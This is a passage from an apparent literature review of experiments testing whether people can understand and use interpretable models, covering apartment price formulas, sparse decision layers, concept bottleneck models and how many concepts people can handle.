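These tasks tested whether people could read and apply rules. The researchers wrote the rules by hand and used no trained model, so the tasks could not test whether an explanation was faithful to one. Participants also could not notice that a recommendation was bad for the alien, because the rules were the only standard for a good recommendation.

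### Following good predictions

On ordinary apartments, the price models were more accurate than the people using them. People with a model did better than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions. A useful way of presenting the model would therefore have kept people's final estimates close to its predictions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the two-feature model with visible weights more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights. They found no significant difference in the first experiment (p = 0.50) or the second (p = 0.63). They sized the first experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so it could have missed a smaller one.

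In the first experiment, people reported more confidence in the small visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But their estimates were no closer to its predictions, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. People's reported confidence was a poor guide to how they used the model, as were their judgments that an explanation was plausible or satisfying.

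The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a different measure. A person's final estimate can be close to the prediction because the person changed their mind or because they already agreed with it. To separate these cases, the researchers asked for estimates of all twelve apartments before they introduced the model, and then calculated the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

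Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice again did not differ significantly between the small visible model and the large hidden one (p = 0.21). Labeling the large hidden model's predictions "Human Expert" for some participants made no significant difference either.

The two models differed in more than their number of features, and this may have affected how much people trusted them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people may have thought the two-feature model too simple, because they could see six features that it ignored. They also suggest that people may have taken the eight-feature model's negative weight for the total number of rooms as a mistake, when it was there to allow for the correlation with bedrooms and bathrooms. People might have trusted the small model more if they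 had been told that the other six features would not have improved the predictions.

The form of an explanation may also affect how much people rely on a model. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each decided on eight loan applications with different kinds of help from an AI system. Explanations that listed important features did not make people more accurate than other kinds of help did. Counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would have reversed the decision, improved accuracy and made people rely more on the system when it was right. However, people found them harder to understand. The study did not vary the number of features, so it doesn't test whether smaller models would have helped people do better.

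### The one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also wanted to know whether people would notice a bad prediction. The price formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overprices apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The last two apartments in the first two experiments were of this kind.

One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. The two models disagreed about this apartment even after rounding, so the researchers invented another with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet:

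3 × 350,000 + 726 × 1,000 − 260,000 = 1,516,000

Both models' predictions rounded to $1.5 million. The apartment was invented, so there is no sale price to compare them with, but people without a model gave lower estimates than people who had one.

On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people who did not, even though the weights show exactly what is wrong. This happened in both the first experiment (p = 0.003) and the second (p < 0.001). On the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in their distance from the model's prediction, but the final estimates of people who saw the weights were further from the true price in both experiments.

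This finding has more to do with visible weights than with small models. The number of features had no significant effect on estimates for the three-bathroom apartment in the first experiment (p = 0.29). It had a significant effect in the second and third (p = 0.045 and p = 0.001), but these tests don't show the direction of the effect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not consider the effect strong, and they used only the two-feature model in their last experiment.

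They proposed two reasons why visible weights might make people's estimates worse. One is information overload. With so many numbers on the screen, people may overlook the apartment's odd layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency of a recently seen number to pull later estimates towards it. When people gave their final estimate, their own guess about the model's prediction was still on the screen. People who could see the small model had guessed its prediction well, but that prediction was too high, so they had a poor anchor. People who could not see the weights seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low a prediction, which happened to be a better anchor.

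The third experiment changed both conditions. People priced every apartment before they had heard of a model, so they could look at the layout without distraction. When they gave their final estimate, the number on the screen was their own first estimate. Visible weights no longer made people worse at correcting the error (p = 0.85 on the three-bathroom apartment). This result fits both explanations, so separating them required another experiment.

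The fourth experiment had 800 participants and dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. It kept the three-bathroom apartment and added a more unusual one, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, for which the formula gives $1,140,000. With each of these apartments, half of the participants saw a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account.

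Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated predictions on both apartments (p < 0.001). Nobody had guessed the model's prediction first, so anchoring on that guess can't fully explain this. With the message, people made larger corrections overall, and seeing the weights no longer had a significant effect (p = 0.996 for the first apartment and 0.10 for the second).

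This supports, but doesn't prove, the idea that people with visible weights had overlooked the layout. The message included an instruction to adjust as well as what to notice, so someone who had seen the three bathrooms but trusted the formula might have changed their estimate because of the instruction. "Overload" may also be too strong a word, since the two-feature formula has only three numbers, which is within even the lower estimates of working memory capacity. A simpler possibility is that people spend less time looking at the apartment because the formula gives them something else to read and check.

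There is some evidence of a similar problem in medicine. Lage and colleagues cite Bussone and colleagues' 2015 study of clinical decision support systems. Very detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this overreliance but lowered trust.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest three remedies: warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before showing them the model, or hiding the weights until someone asks for them. The fourth experiment supports the warning, and the third supports asking first, though the third experiment also changed the anchor. They did not test hiding the weights until someone asks. A warning requires a system that can recognise unusual cases, whereas the researchers already knew which cases in the experiment were unusual.

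Visible weights did help the researchers find the error. They designed the test apartments by reading the formula and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a hidden model. But they were looking for faults in the model, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another and nobody asked them to check the formula. The experiments therefore don't show that visible weights would hinder someone auditing a model.

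### Picking the better of two models

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) gave people a task closer to auditing. Its 796 participants saw explanations of two models that predict the nightly price of Airbnb listings, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. The Los Angeles model did worse on the test, which used New York listings.

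In each of ten rounds, participants saw both models' predictions and errors for a single listing, along with a bar chart of each model's most important features. The charts had between 1 and 19 bars. The researchers found no evidence that the number of features affected whether participants chose the better model (estimated effect 0.02, 95 percent interval −0.03 to 0.06).

That interval may be wider than it looks. The estimate is in log-odds, and if it applies to each extra feature, going from 1 feature to 19 multiplies the effect by 18. For a person who would choose correctly half the time with one feature, the interval then runs from 37 to 75 percent correct with 19. A result like this can't rule out a meaningful effect in either direction.

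The charts also gave people little help, so the number of bars in them can hardly have mattered. Some charts showed the weights of ridge or lasso regressions, which are linear models, and others used SHAP, which divides a complex model's prediction among its features. People chose correctly 50.9 percent of the time with ridge, 54.2 percent with lasso and 61.6 percent with SHAP, compared with 54.8 percent for a control group that saw random weights. Dinu and colleagues think that some people may have simply picked the model with the smaller error on the listing they saw, although the instructions warned against it.

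In some conditions, the models people compared also had almost the same test scores. When the models used only 19 numerical features, the two ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, and the lasso models were nearly as close. People did best with SHAP when the models used additional features, choosing correctly 69.5 percent of the time. The gap between the models was also widest in that condition, with scores of 0.648 and 0.286.

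Dinu and colleagues present their study as a test of whether the earlier finding about small models extends to another task, not as a challenge to it. The two results are compatible, because someone may be able to work out what a two-feature formula will predict without knowing whether the prediction will be right. The estimate of 0.02 also concerns only the number of features shown on the chart. The models still used all their features, so this part of the Airbnb study, like the bird experiment, tested shorter explanations rather than smaller models.

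### Who took part

The experiments on apartments, aliens, birds and Airbnb listings all recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The apartment study accepted only workers in the United States, and about nine in ten participants in the alien studies lived in the United States or Canada. None of these experiments tested people who use models in their work, such as doctors or loan officers.

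Experts might benefit less from a small model because they can group familiar features. They might also be better at catching errors. An estate agent, for example, would probably notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms without a red message pointing it out. But experience could also make experts quicker to accept a formula that looks reasonable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ for other users, models and fields.

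Pay may also have affected some of the ratings. People in the alien studies rated explanations as easier to use when they could answer faster, but Lage and colleagues point out that finishing sooner also meant earning more per hour. Someone responsible for a loan or a diagnosis has other reasons to want an explanation, and may be willing to spend twenty more seconds on a longer one.

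## Does a sparse last layer make a deep network easier to understand?

The price formulas and alien rules used facts that anyone could read, such as floor area or the weather. A deep network computes its own features, often thousands of them, and only its last layer is a simple weighted sum. In one large experiment, people predicted an image network's responses far better when that layer was sparse. In another study, people compared short lists of reasons from dense and sparse layers, and sparsity made little difference to which list they found more reasonable.

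### Refitting the last layer

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept a trained network's features unchanged and fitted a new decision layer to them. Their main image model was ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Its original decision layer has one weight for each pairing of its 2,048 features with the 1,000 classes, or about two million weights.

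They fitted the new layer with the elastic net, which combines the L1 penalty with the squared penalty of ridge regression. For a single output, the fit minimises

(1/2N) Σᵢ (b + w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ [α Σⱼ |wⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σⱼ wⱼ²]

N is the number of training examples, xᵢ is the list of features of the i-th training example, and yᵢ is its correct output. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α divides it between the L1 penalty and the squared penalty. Only the L1 penalty remains when α = 1, and only the squared penalty remains when α = 0. For classification, the logistic regression error replaces the squared error.

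Each value of λ gives a different layer. Wong and colleagues started with a λ just large enough to keep every weight at zero, so the layer's output did not depend on the photograph. They then lowered λ through 100 values to a thousandth of its starting value, using each solution as the starting point for the next. Statisticians call this series of layers, from empty to dense, the regularization path. Standard software was too slow to do this on a dataset as large as ImageNet, so the researchers wrote a solver that computes the whole path in about six hours on one graphics card.

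To choose a layer from the path, they measured accuracy on a held-out tenth of the training data and took the sparsest layer within 5 percent of the best, a limit they describe as illustrative. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough, and test accuracy fell only from 74.0 to 72.2 percent. Accuracy fell more for a network that recognises ten kinds of scene, from 83.3 to 77.4 percent. For a classifier of insulting comments, it rose from 72.7 to 77.1 percent.

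The features have no names. For image networks, the researchers illustrated each feature with a synthetic picture that activates it as strongly as possible, and with the regions of a real photograph that activate it. For text, they made word clouds of the words that most raise or lower the feature's activation.

### What a list of top reasons leaves out

An analyst could also keep the dense layer and report only its most important features. Lenders do something similar when they give applicants the principal reasons for a credit decision. To test how much of a model such a list captures, Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy with only the five or ten features with the largest weights, and then with only the remaining features.

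The table gives the results as percentages. Guessing would score 0.1 percent on ImageNet, 10 percent on the scenes and 50 percent on the text tasks. The "robust" network is a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input.

| Task | Top features | Dense, all | Dense, top only | Dense, without top | Sparse, all | Sparse, top only | Sparse, without top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
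| ImageNet | 10 | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| ImageNet, robust network | 10 | 61.2 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 60.0 | 45.8 | 19.8 |
| Ten kinds of scene | 10 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
| Positive or negative film review | 5 | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |
| Toxic comment | 5 | 83.3 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 50.0 |
| Severely toxic comment | 5 | 71.5 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 67.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

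When each ImageNet layer keeps only its top ten features, the dense one loses more than 15 points of accuracy and the sparse one loses about 2.5. The dense layer is still right more than half the time without its top ten features, so they are neither sufficient nor necessary. The most extreme case is the film reviews, where the dense layer's top five features alone do little better than chance and removing them hardly changes the accuracy, so they would be a misleading explanation of the model's predictions.

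Sparsity did not always determine whether a short list of features was enough. For the ten scenes, the dense layer's top ten features worked as well as all 2,048. For severely toxic comments, five features were too few even for the sparse layer, which did no better than chance. A short list is therefore safe to rely on only after someone has checked how much of that particular model it covers.

The test has two limits as a guide to explaining single decisions. It ranked features by their weights, whereas a list of reasons for one decision would normally rank them by contribution, which also depends on how active each feature is on that input. It also measured accuracy rather than agreement with the full layer, so a shortened layer could be right as often as the full one but on different photographs.

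### Predicting which photograph scores highest

Wong and colleagues then tested simulatability with workers on Mechanical Turk. They picked 100 ImageNet classes at random and made ten tasks per class for each layer, which gave 1,000 tasks each for the dense and sparse layers. Each task showed pictures of five features that the layer used to recognise the class, with a number for the importance of each, but did not name the class. The worker had to choose which of three photographs best matched the features.

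The correct choice was the photograph that the model gave the highest probability of belonging to the hidden class. It came from the top 0.01 percent of test images for the class, while the others came from the 98th to 99th percentile and the 90th to 95th. Up to five workers did each task, and the researchers took a majority vote weighted by the workers' confidence.

The vote was correct in 63.0 percent of tasks for the sparse layer and 35.6 percent for the dense one, each with a margin of error of about three points. Guessing would be correct in 33.3 percent of tasks.

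Workers could not have succeeded just by spotting the hidden class, because the highest-scoring photograph showed something else in roughly three-fifths of the tasks, judging from the published averages. In those tasks, the vote was correct 57.3 percent of the time for the sparse layer and 30.6 percent for the dense one. When the photograph did show the hidden class, the vote was correct 72.2 percent of the time for the sparse layer and 44.0 percent for the dense one.

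The selection of the five features probably put the dense layer at a disadvantage. The researchers drew five at random from all the features whose weight was more than 5 percent of the largest weight. The sparse layer used about 39 features per class, so five were at least an eighth of the total on average. The dense layer used 2,048. If 500 of those passed the threshold, workers saw one in a hundred and probably missed the most important ones.

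A random sample is a reasonable way to test how much a typical part of the layer reveals. But someone explaining a dense model would show the features with the largest weights, and workers might then have done better than chance. Wong and colleagues used a fairer rule for the illustrations in their paper. They drew the dense layer's features from its top k by weight, where k is the number of features the sparse layer used for that class.

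But a fairer rule might not have closed the gap. The experiment used a robust network, and in the truncation test on such a network, the top ten features kept 76 percent of the sparse layer's accuracy but only 47 percent of the dense layer's. Workers would therefore have learned less about the model even from the dense layer's best features, though it is unclear how much of the 27-point difference would have remained.

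The researchers chose a robust network because pictures of its features are easier to recognise. That network is much less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, and its sparse version in this experiment scored 57.7 percent on ImageNet. A sparse layer might help people less with an ordinary network, whose feature pictures are often hard to make out.

### Finding a bias in a toxic-comment filter

The researchers also used sparse layers to look for faults in two classifiers of toxic comments built on BERT, a language model that turns text into features. Earlier work had found that one of them, Toxic-BERT, treated mentions of nationality, religion or sexual identity as signs of toxicity. This was easy to see in the sparse layer, where such words made up 27 percent of the word clouds for features that indicated toxicity. They made up only 7.5 percent in the dense layer, even across the ten features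 with the largest weights.

Other developers had trained the second classifier, Debiased-BERT, to remove this bias. Its word clouds for toxicity no longer featured identity words, but those words made up 43 percent of the clouds for features that indicated a non-toxic comment. Wong and colleagues suspected that the training had reversed the bias instead of removing it. They added the word "christianity" to the end of comments that the sparse model had correctly labelled as toxic. This changed the label to non-toxic 74.4 percent of the time with the sparse layer and 62.2 percent of the time with the original dense layer, so the fault they had found using the sparse layer was also present in the original model.

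In the paper's three printed examples, the toxicity score started at 0.51 or 0.52 and fell by between 0.03 and 0.06, just enough to cross the threshold of 0.5. The bias may therefore matter mainly for borderline comments. The flip rate for a neutral word would help show how much of the effect comes from the word's meaning. The people who read the word clouds were the researchers, who already knew about the bias in Toxic-BERT. This case shows that a sparse layer can reveal a fault, but it does not measure how often other people would find one.

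Two further tests compared the sparse and dense layers more directly. In one, a program replaced a positive word in a film review with a negative word that the same feature responded to, such as "irritating" for "likable". This reversed the predicted sentiment 73.1 percent of the time for the sparse layer and 52.2 percent for the dense one. In the other, Mechanical Turk workers looked at photographs from two ImageNet classes that strongly activated a shared feature. They found a common pattern in 20 percent more cases when the feature came from the sparse layer.

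Sparse layers also made some errors easy to trace. The researchers could correct over 30 percent of the sparse ImageNet model's mistakes by setting a single feature to zero for each one. In a similar test with the robust network, workers said that the feature causing the error matched the misclassified photograph 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 16.6 percent for a random feature. They could see what had caused the error, but this test had no dense layer for comparison.

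### When people judge which reasons look better

When a sparse layer uses unnamed features, people still have to work out what each feature means. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made this criticism of the earlier work in *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models* and built a concept bottleneck model instead. The language model GPT-3 suggested its concepts, and CLIP replaced human labels. For the ImageNet version, the researchers used about 4,500 concepts and fitted the decision layer with Wong and colleagues' solver, keeping 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

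This sparse layer was less accurate than a dense one trained on the same concepts. It scored 72.0 percent on ImageNet, against 74.1 percent for the dense layer, and 43.7 percent on a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, against 48.3 percent. There would be little reason to accept this loss if the sparse layer didn't make explanations easier to use.

Mechanical Turk workers compared explanations from the sparse concept model with those from three others: an ordinary ResNet-50, the same network with a sparse decision layer, and the concept model with a dense one. Each explanation listed the five concepts that contributed most to a prediction, without numbers. An automatic method named the features of the two ordinary networks. Workers said which list was more reasonable and why. The researchers used 350 photographs that all four models had classified correctly, and three workers judged each comparison,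 which gave 3,150 judgements.

Workers preferred the sparse concept model to the ordinary dense network 64.2 percent of the time and to the ordinary sparse network 65.2 percent of the time. Many answers were inconsistent. For example, some workers rated two lists as equal but also gave a reason for preferring one. When the researchers excluded everyone who gave an inconsistent answer, the figures rose to 74.4 and 78.8 percent.

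Sparsity had little effect for either kind of model. Workers had no strong preference between the sparse and dense concept models, and the ordinary network did no better against the concept model when its decision layer was sparse. Oikarinen and colleagues had expected sparsity to help. They suggest that a dense and a sparse model often have similar top-five concept lists, but that the five concepts account for only a few percent of the dense model's decision and often 60 to 70 percent of the sparse model's. Workers saw only the concepts' names, so they could not see this difference.

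A list of the top features can leave out most of the dense model's score. In its full explanation for a photograph of a toy poodle, a chart shows the ten largest contributions, including "long, curly hair" and "a marshmallow", and one more bar for the sum of 4,512 other features, which makes up almost all of the score.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The two studies gave people different tasks. Wong and colleagues' workers had to use the features to predict a response, and the answer depended on what the model computed. The workers who compared lists could answer by checking whether the names fit the photograph, which doesn't depend on how the model used those features. They gave "more relevant to the image" as a reason 80 percent of the time and "more informative" only about 30 percent of the time.

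Suppose a sparse and a dense model each give a photograph a score of 20, and the explanation for each score lists the same five concepts. Those concepts contribute 13 points in the sparse model and 0.6 in the dense one. A person asked which list is more reasonable should have no preference, because the lists are identical. But removing the five concepts would lower the sparse model's score to 7 and the dense model's only to 19.4, so someone who relied on the list to predict that effect would be roughly right about the sparse model and badly wrong about the dense one.

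The studies also selected features differently, which could explain part of the disagreement. The comparison of lists used each model's top five concepts, which show a dense model at its best, while the prediction experiment used a random five. Asking people to predict both kinds of model from their top five features would separate the effect of the question from that of the selection. The truncation results suggest that sparse layers would still do better, but by less than 27 points.

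### Later tests with people

Two newer papers, *CI-CBM* (2026) and *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), assume that sparse layers are more interpretable and cite Wong and colleagues for the claim. *CI-CBM* also gives some evidence that sparsity need not reduce accuracy, since its sparse layer was more accurate than a dense one in five of six comparisons, though mostly by small margins. Other designs simplify the layer further. In *CHiQPM* (2025), every class uses the same number of features and every weight is 0 or 1, so a class score is the sum of that class's features.

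When researchers do ask people, they often ask which explanation people prefer. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) followed the procedure of the label-free study but also displayed the weights of the top five concepts. People preferred the new model's explanations, mostly because they found them more relevant or informative.

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, came closer to testing whether people can use the explanations. They showed 50 people the concepts that various models had found active in an image and how much each concept contributed, then asked whether the model had classified the image correctly. Each person judged 30 images on a scale from "almost sure it's wrong" (−2) to "almost sure it's right" (+2). In these models, few concepts were active per image, and the weights of the decision layer were also sparse.

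The average rating rose with the share of active concepts that were in the image according to human labels (r = 0.94). Its correlation with sparsity was weaker and not significant (r = 0.63, p = 0.09), but with only eight models, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Sparser models also tended to select more correct concepts in these experiments, so the two influences are hard to separate.

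Two equally short lists of active attributes can differ greatly in quality. On bird photographs with 312 possible attributes, the best model in the study and a version of the label-free model both left about 96 percent of the attributes inactive, or 11 or 12 active per bird. About six of the active attributes were correct in the best model, compared with about two in the label-free version. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the label-free method, which was designed for a much larger set of concepts.

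Panousis and Marcos call the average rating "trust". It measures how often people believed that a model was right, not how often they judged correctly, so a person who confidently accepts a wrong answer raises the score. People did not trust the more accurate models more. The correlation between accuracy and trust was negative but not significant (r = −0.47, p = 0.24).

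## How many concepts can people use?

Ramaswamy and colleagues put the limit at 32 concepts. In their experiment, people overlooked more of the concepts in a photograph when they had a longer list to check, and few wanted an explanation with more than 32. But people chose the right answer about as often with 32 concepts as with 8, so the limit is based mainly on their stated preferences. In another experiment, people given only five concepts did worse than guessing because the concepts were hard to interpret.

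### Checking a photograph against a list

The experiment had 125 participants from Mechanical Turk and used weighted sums of concepts like the one for the bedroom. The classifier behind that example has 365 classes, but participants chose among only four scenes. This kept the task manageable, so that its difficulty would depend on the length of the explanations.

Three groups of participants worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each photograph, they ticked the concepts they could see, and the web page added up the weights to give a score for each of the four scenes. They then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. The scenes had letters instead of names, so nobody could answer "kitchen" just because the photograph showed one.

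A fourth group saw example photographs instead of concepts. For each scene, they saw ten photographs that the model had assigned to it, and they used them to decide which scene the new photograph belonged to.

All four groups worked with the same five sets of ten photographs. Half of each set showed places such as shops, markets and towns, and half showed homes or hotels. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ten photographs were too many for people given 32 concepts, so they showed those participants five each and recruited 50 of them instead of 25. Each group therefore saw 250 photographs in total, counting repeats.

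In the table, the figures in brackets are standard deviations. Guessing would give the right scene 25 percent of the time.

| Explanation | People | Share of concepts present that people ticked | Right scene | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% (27.7) | 64.8% (23.9) | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% (28.5) | 63.2% (26.9) | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% (24.9) | 63.6% (22.2) | 46.2 seconds |
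| Example photographs | 25 | no concepts to tick | 60.0% (30.2) | 11.6 seconds |

For the three groups with concepts, the figures for the right scene are based on the boxes that participants ticked, not the scenes they chose. The researchers worked out which scene scored highest given those boxes and treated it as the participant's prediction. They also used only photographs for which the explanation gives the model's answer when every concept is labelled correctly. Someone who ticked the boxes perfectly would have scored 100 percent, so all the errors in these three groups came from mistakes in ticking.

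### More oversights but no more wrong answers

The share of concepts that people found fell by about 15 percentage points between the shortest list and the longest. If the standard deviations describe differences between participants, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller differences between 8 and 16 concepts, and between 16 and 32, could easily be due to chance.

This measure counts only oversights, so a participant who ticked every box would get a perfect score even though many of the ticks would be wrong.

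Length may not be the only reason for the decline, because the longer lists probably contained harder concepts. One published list of 32 includes "bucket", "pedestal" and "trade name". It also includes both "pot" and "flowerpot", and both "stairs" and "stairway", which are hard to tell apart. A shorter list in the practice task has larger or more familiar things, such as a wall, a door and a person. People may have missed a bucket because it is small rather than because the list was long. The researchers could separate these explanations by comparing how often people find the same eight concepts in lists of different lengths.

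Participants also hurried more when there were more concepts. Their total time rose, but the median times work out at about 2.2 seconds per concept with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. In the experiments on alien recipes, people also took longer over longer rules and made few extra mistakes.

The extra oversights did not lead to noticeably more wrong answers. People got 64.8 percent of the scenes right with 8 concepts and 63.6 percent with 32. The groups were small, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 10.

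The oversights may have mattered so little because some concepts have very small weights. In one published explanation from the group with 32 concepts, a skyscraper lowers a scene's score by 2.73, while a mountain raises it by only 0.07. Overlooking the mountain would rarely change which scene has the highest score. Small weights can add up, as they did in the bedroom example, but mistakes on positive and negative weights partly cancel out.

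Another reason may be that participants didn't have to weigh the concepts themselves. In a study by Dubey and colleagues, people had to combine terms in their heads to predict a bird classifier's output. Their scores were highest with seven terms and fell with longer lists. The number of concepts people can use may therefore depend on how much of this work the computer does for them.

The selection of photographs also hid the main advantage of longer explanations, which is that they match the model more often. Suppose that explanations with 8 concepts match it on 60 percent of all photographs and explanations with 32 concepts on 80 percent. If people reach the right scene 64 percent of the time when an explanation of either length matches the model, they would be right on about 38 percent of all photographs with the short explanations and 51 percent with the long ones, ignoring cases where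 a mistake happens to lead to the right scene. The long explanations would then be more useful, even though people overlook more of their concepts.

The comparison with examples is less favourable to concepts than the table suggests. The groups given concepts scored three to five points higher than the group given examples, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The concept groups also took longer, and they saw only photographs for which their explanations could lead to the right answer.

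### Where the limit of 32 comes from

In the second part of the experiment, participants chose whether they would prefer explanations with up to 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. They saw explanations of the scene "embassy" at different lengths and a bar chart of how often explanations of each length matched the model's prediction. Longer explanations generally matched more often, so participants had to decide how much simplicity to give up for a better match.

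Most participants (82 percent) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts. The most popular choice was 16, with 33 percent, followed by 8 with 28 percent and 32 with 21 percent. Another 12 percent chose 4, and 6 percent chose 64. One participant wrote "the lesser, the better", while another chose 16 because longer explanations did not seem much more correct.

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that an explanation should have fewer than 32 concepts, but the recognition task gives no reason to choose 32 in particular. The share of concepts that participants found dropped most between list lengths of 8 and 16, and nobody had to check more than 32 concepts, so there is no evidence that performance suddenly gets worse at 32.

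The preferences don't clearly support a limit of 32 either. By these figures, 73 percent of people wanted 16 concepts or fewer. People also had no option between 32 and 64, so a limit of 45 would fit the answers just as well. They were reacting to one particular bar chart. If a model's explanations became much more accurate between 32 and 64 concepts, more people might accept the longer list.

The researchers warn that these preferences may not hold for everyone. Participants rated their experience with machine learning at 2.5 out of 5 on average, between having heard of a few ideas and knowing the basics. A developer looking for faults in a model might accept a longer explanation if it were more accurate. The researchers don't expect machine learning experience to affect the recognition task, which is only about what a photograph shows. Knowledge of the subject could still matter, since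 finding a bone spur in an x-ray, unlike finding a bed in a bedroom, takes training.

Ramaswamy and colleagues contrast their limit with the hundreds or thousands of concepts in existing methods. But those are often the concepts a method can choose from, and the explanation a person reads may contain far fewer. NetDissect, for example, gives each neuron only one name, and the explanation of the topiary garden used only seven concepts. The limit applies more directly to the concept bottleneck model for birds, where a class score can depend on all 112 attributes.

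### Five concepts that misled people

A short list doesn't help if people can't tell what its concepts mean. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people discover which features of a picture a model relies on. It compared concept-based explanations with a much simpler aid, a display of pictures sorted by the model's predictions.

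The pictures showed two invented animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. In a Peeky, one pair of legs sits further in along the spine, and in a Stretchy it sits further out. The researchers could also vary the animal's colour, the shape of its blocks, its posture and the background. When the leg position was ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so the model could classify the animals more accurately by using colour as well.

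The researchers then checked what the model had learned by changing one feature at a time. Moving the legs reversed its prediction for 41.7 percent of pictures, compared with 7.1 percent for changing the colour, 3.9 percent for the blocks' shape and 2.6 percent for the background. Changing the shape tended to shift the prediction in a consistent direction, but the background's effect was random. The correct answer was therefore that legs, colour and shape were relevant and that background and posture were not.

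The preregistered study had 240 participants, all with academic degrees. They watched three training videos and had to pass a quiz after each. Each participant then saw 50 pictures, presented in one of three ways:

- a grid in which the columns ran from pictures the model confidently called Peeky to pictures it confidently called Stretchy;
- rows of counterfactual pictures, in which an animal changed gradually as the model's score changed;
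- five concepts that a program had found in the model's activations, illustrated by pictures with highlighted regions.

Participants decided whether each of the five features was relevant to the model. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers suggested that they had copied text or seriously misunderstood the task, and analysed the remaining 192. People who saw the grid were right 80.8 percent of the time, and people who saw the counterfactual pictures were right 84.5 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.441). People who saw the concepts were right about 32 percent of the time, far less than people who saw the grid (P < 0.001) and less than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

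A score that low means the concepts misled people. Only 18.6 percent of those who saw the concepts correctly said the background was irrelevant, compared with 95.8 percent of those who saw the grid. Fewer than half recognised that the legs mattered, although the legs had by far the largest effect on the model.

People's written answers help explain the confusion. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but one participant complained that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Highlighting also can't separate colour from shape, because both appear in the same part of the picture.

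This was a difficult test for concepts. Sixt and colleagues designed the pictures to have overlapping features and expected the concept explanation to do worse than the grid. The five concepts had no names, and each was only weakly correlated with the model's score (between 0.21 and 0.34). People might do better with named concepts that correlate more strongly with the score. The study always used five concepts, so it doesn't show whether more or fewer would have helped. It does show that five can be too many to interpret when their meaning is unclear.

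Only 59.2 percent of people who used the grid noticed that colour mattered. Some expected every blue animal to be a Peeky if colour was relevant, so they dismissed colour when they found an exception.

### Twenty concepts in a text classifier

In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the concepts themselves clearer. Their text classifier, ECO-Concept, finds its own concepts and highlights the words that express them. During training, one language model summarises the highlighted passages for each concept, and a second uses the summary to mark related words in new texts. The classifier is penalised when its highlighting differs from those marks, which favours concepts that a short description can capture.

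One study compared ECO-Concept with three earlier methods, each with 20 concepts. In one test, 42 people saw four highlighted texts at a time and tried to pick the one that did not share a concept with the others. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. In another test, 24 people predicted a model's output for 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles, first without an explanation and then with one.

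The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two kinds of text that appeared in both tests.

| Explanation | Odd one out, beer | Odd one out, news | Model's output, beer | Model's output, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | not tested | 80.8 | 70.8 |
| Concept-Shap | 48.3 | 68.3 | 83.3 | 78.3 |
| ProtoTEx | 50.0 | 75.0 | 95.0 | 78.3 |
| Cockatiel | 63.3 | 76.7 | 96.7 | 83.3 |
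| ECO-Concept | 75.0 | 90.0 | 98.3 | 86.7 |

ECO-Concept's advantage is clearer for recognising concepts than for predicting outputs. Three people judged each text, so each method's prediction score for each kind of text appears to be based on 60 answers. If so, ECO-Concept beat Cockatiel by one answer for beer reviews and two for news articles.

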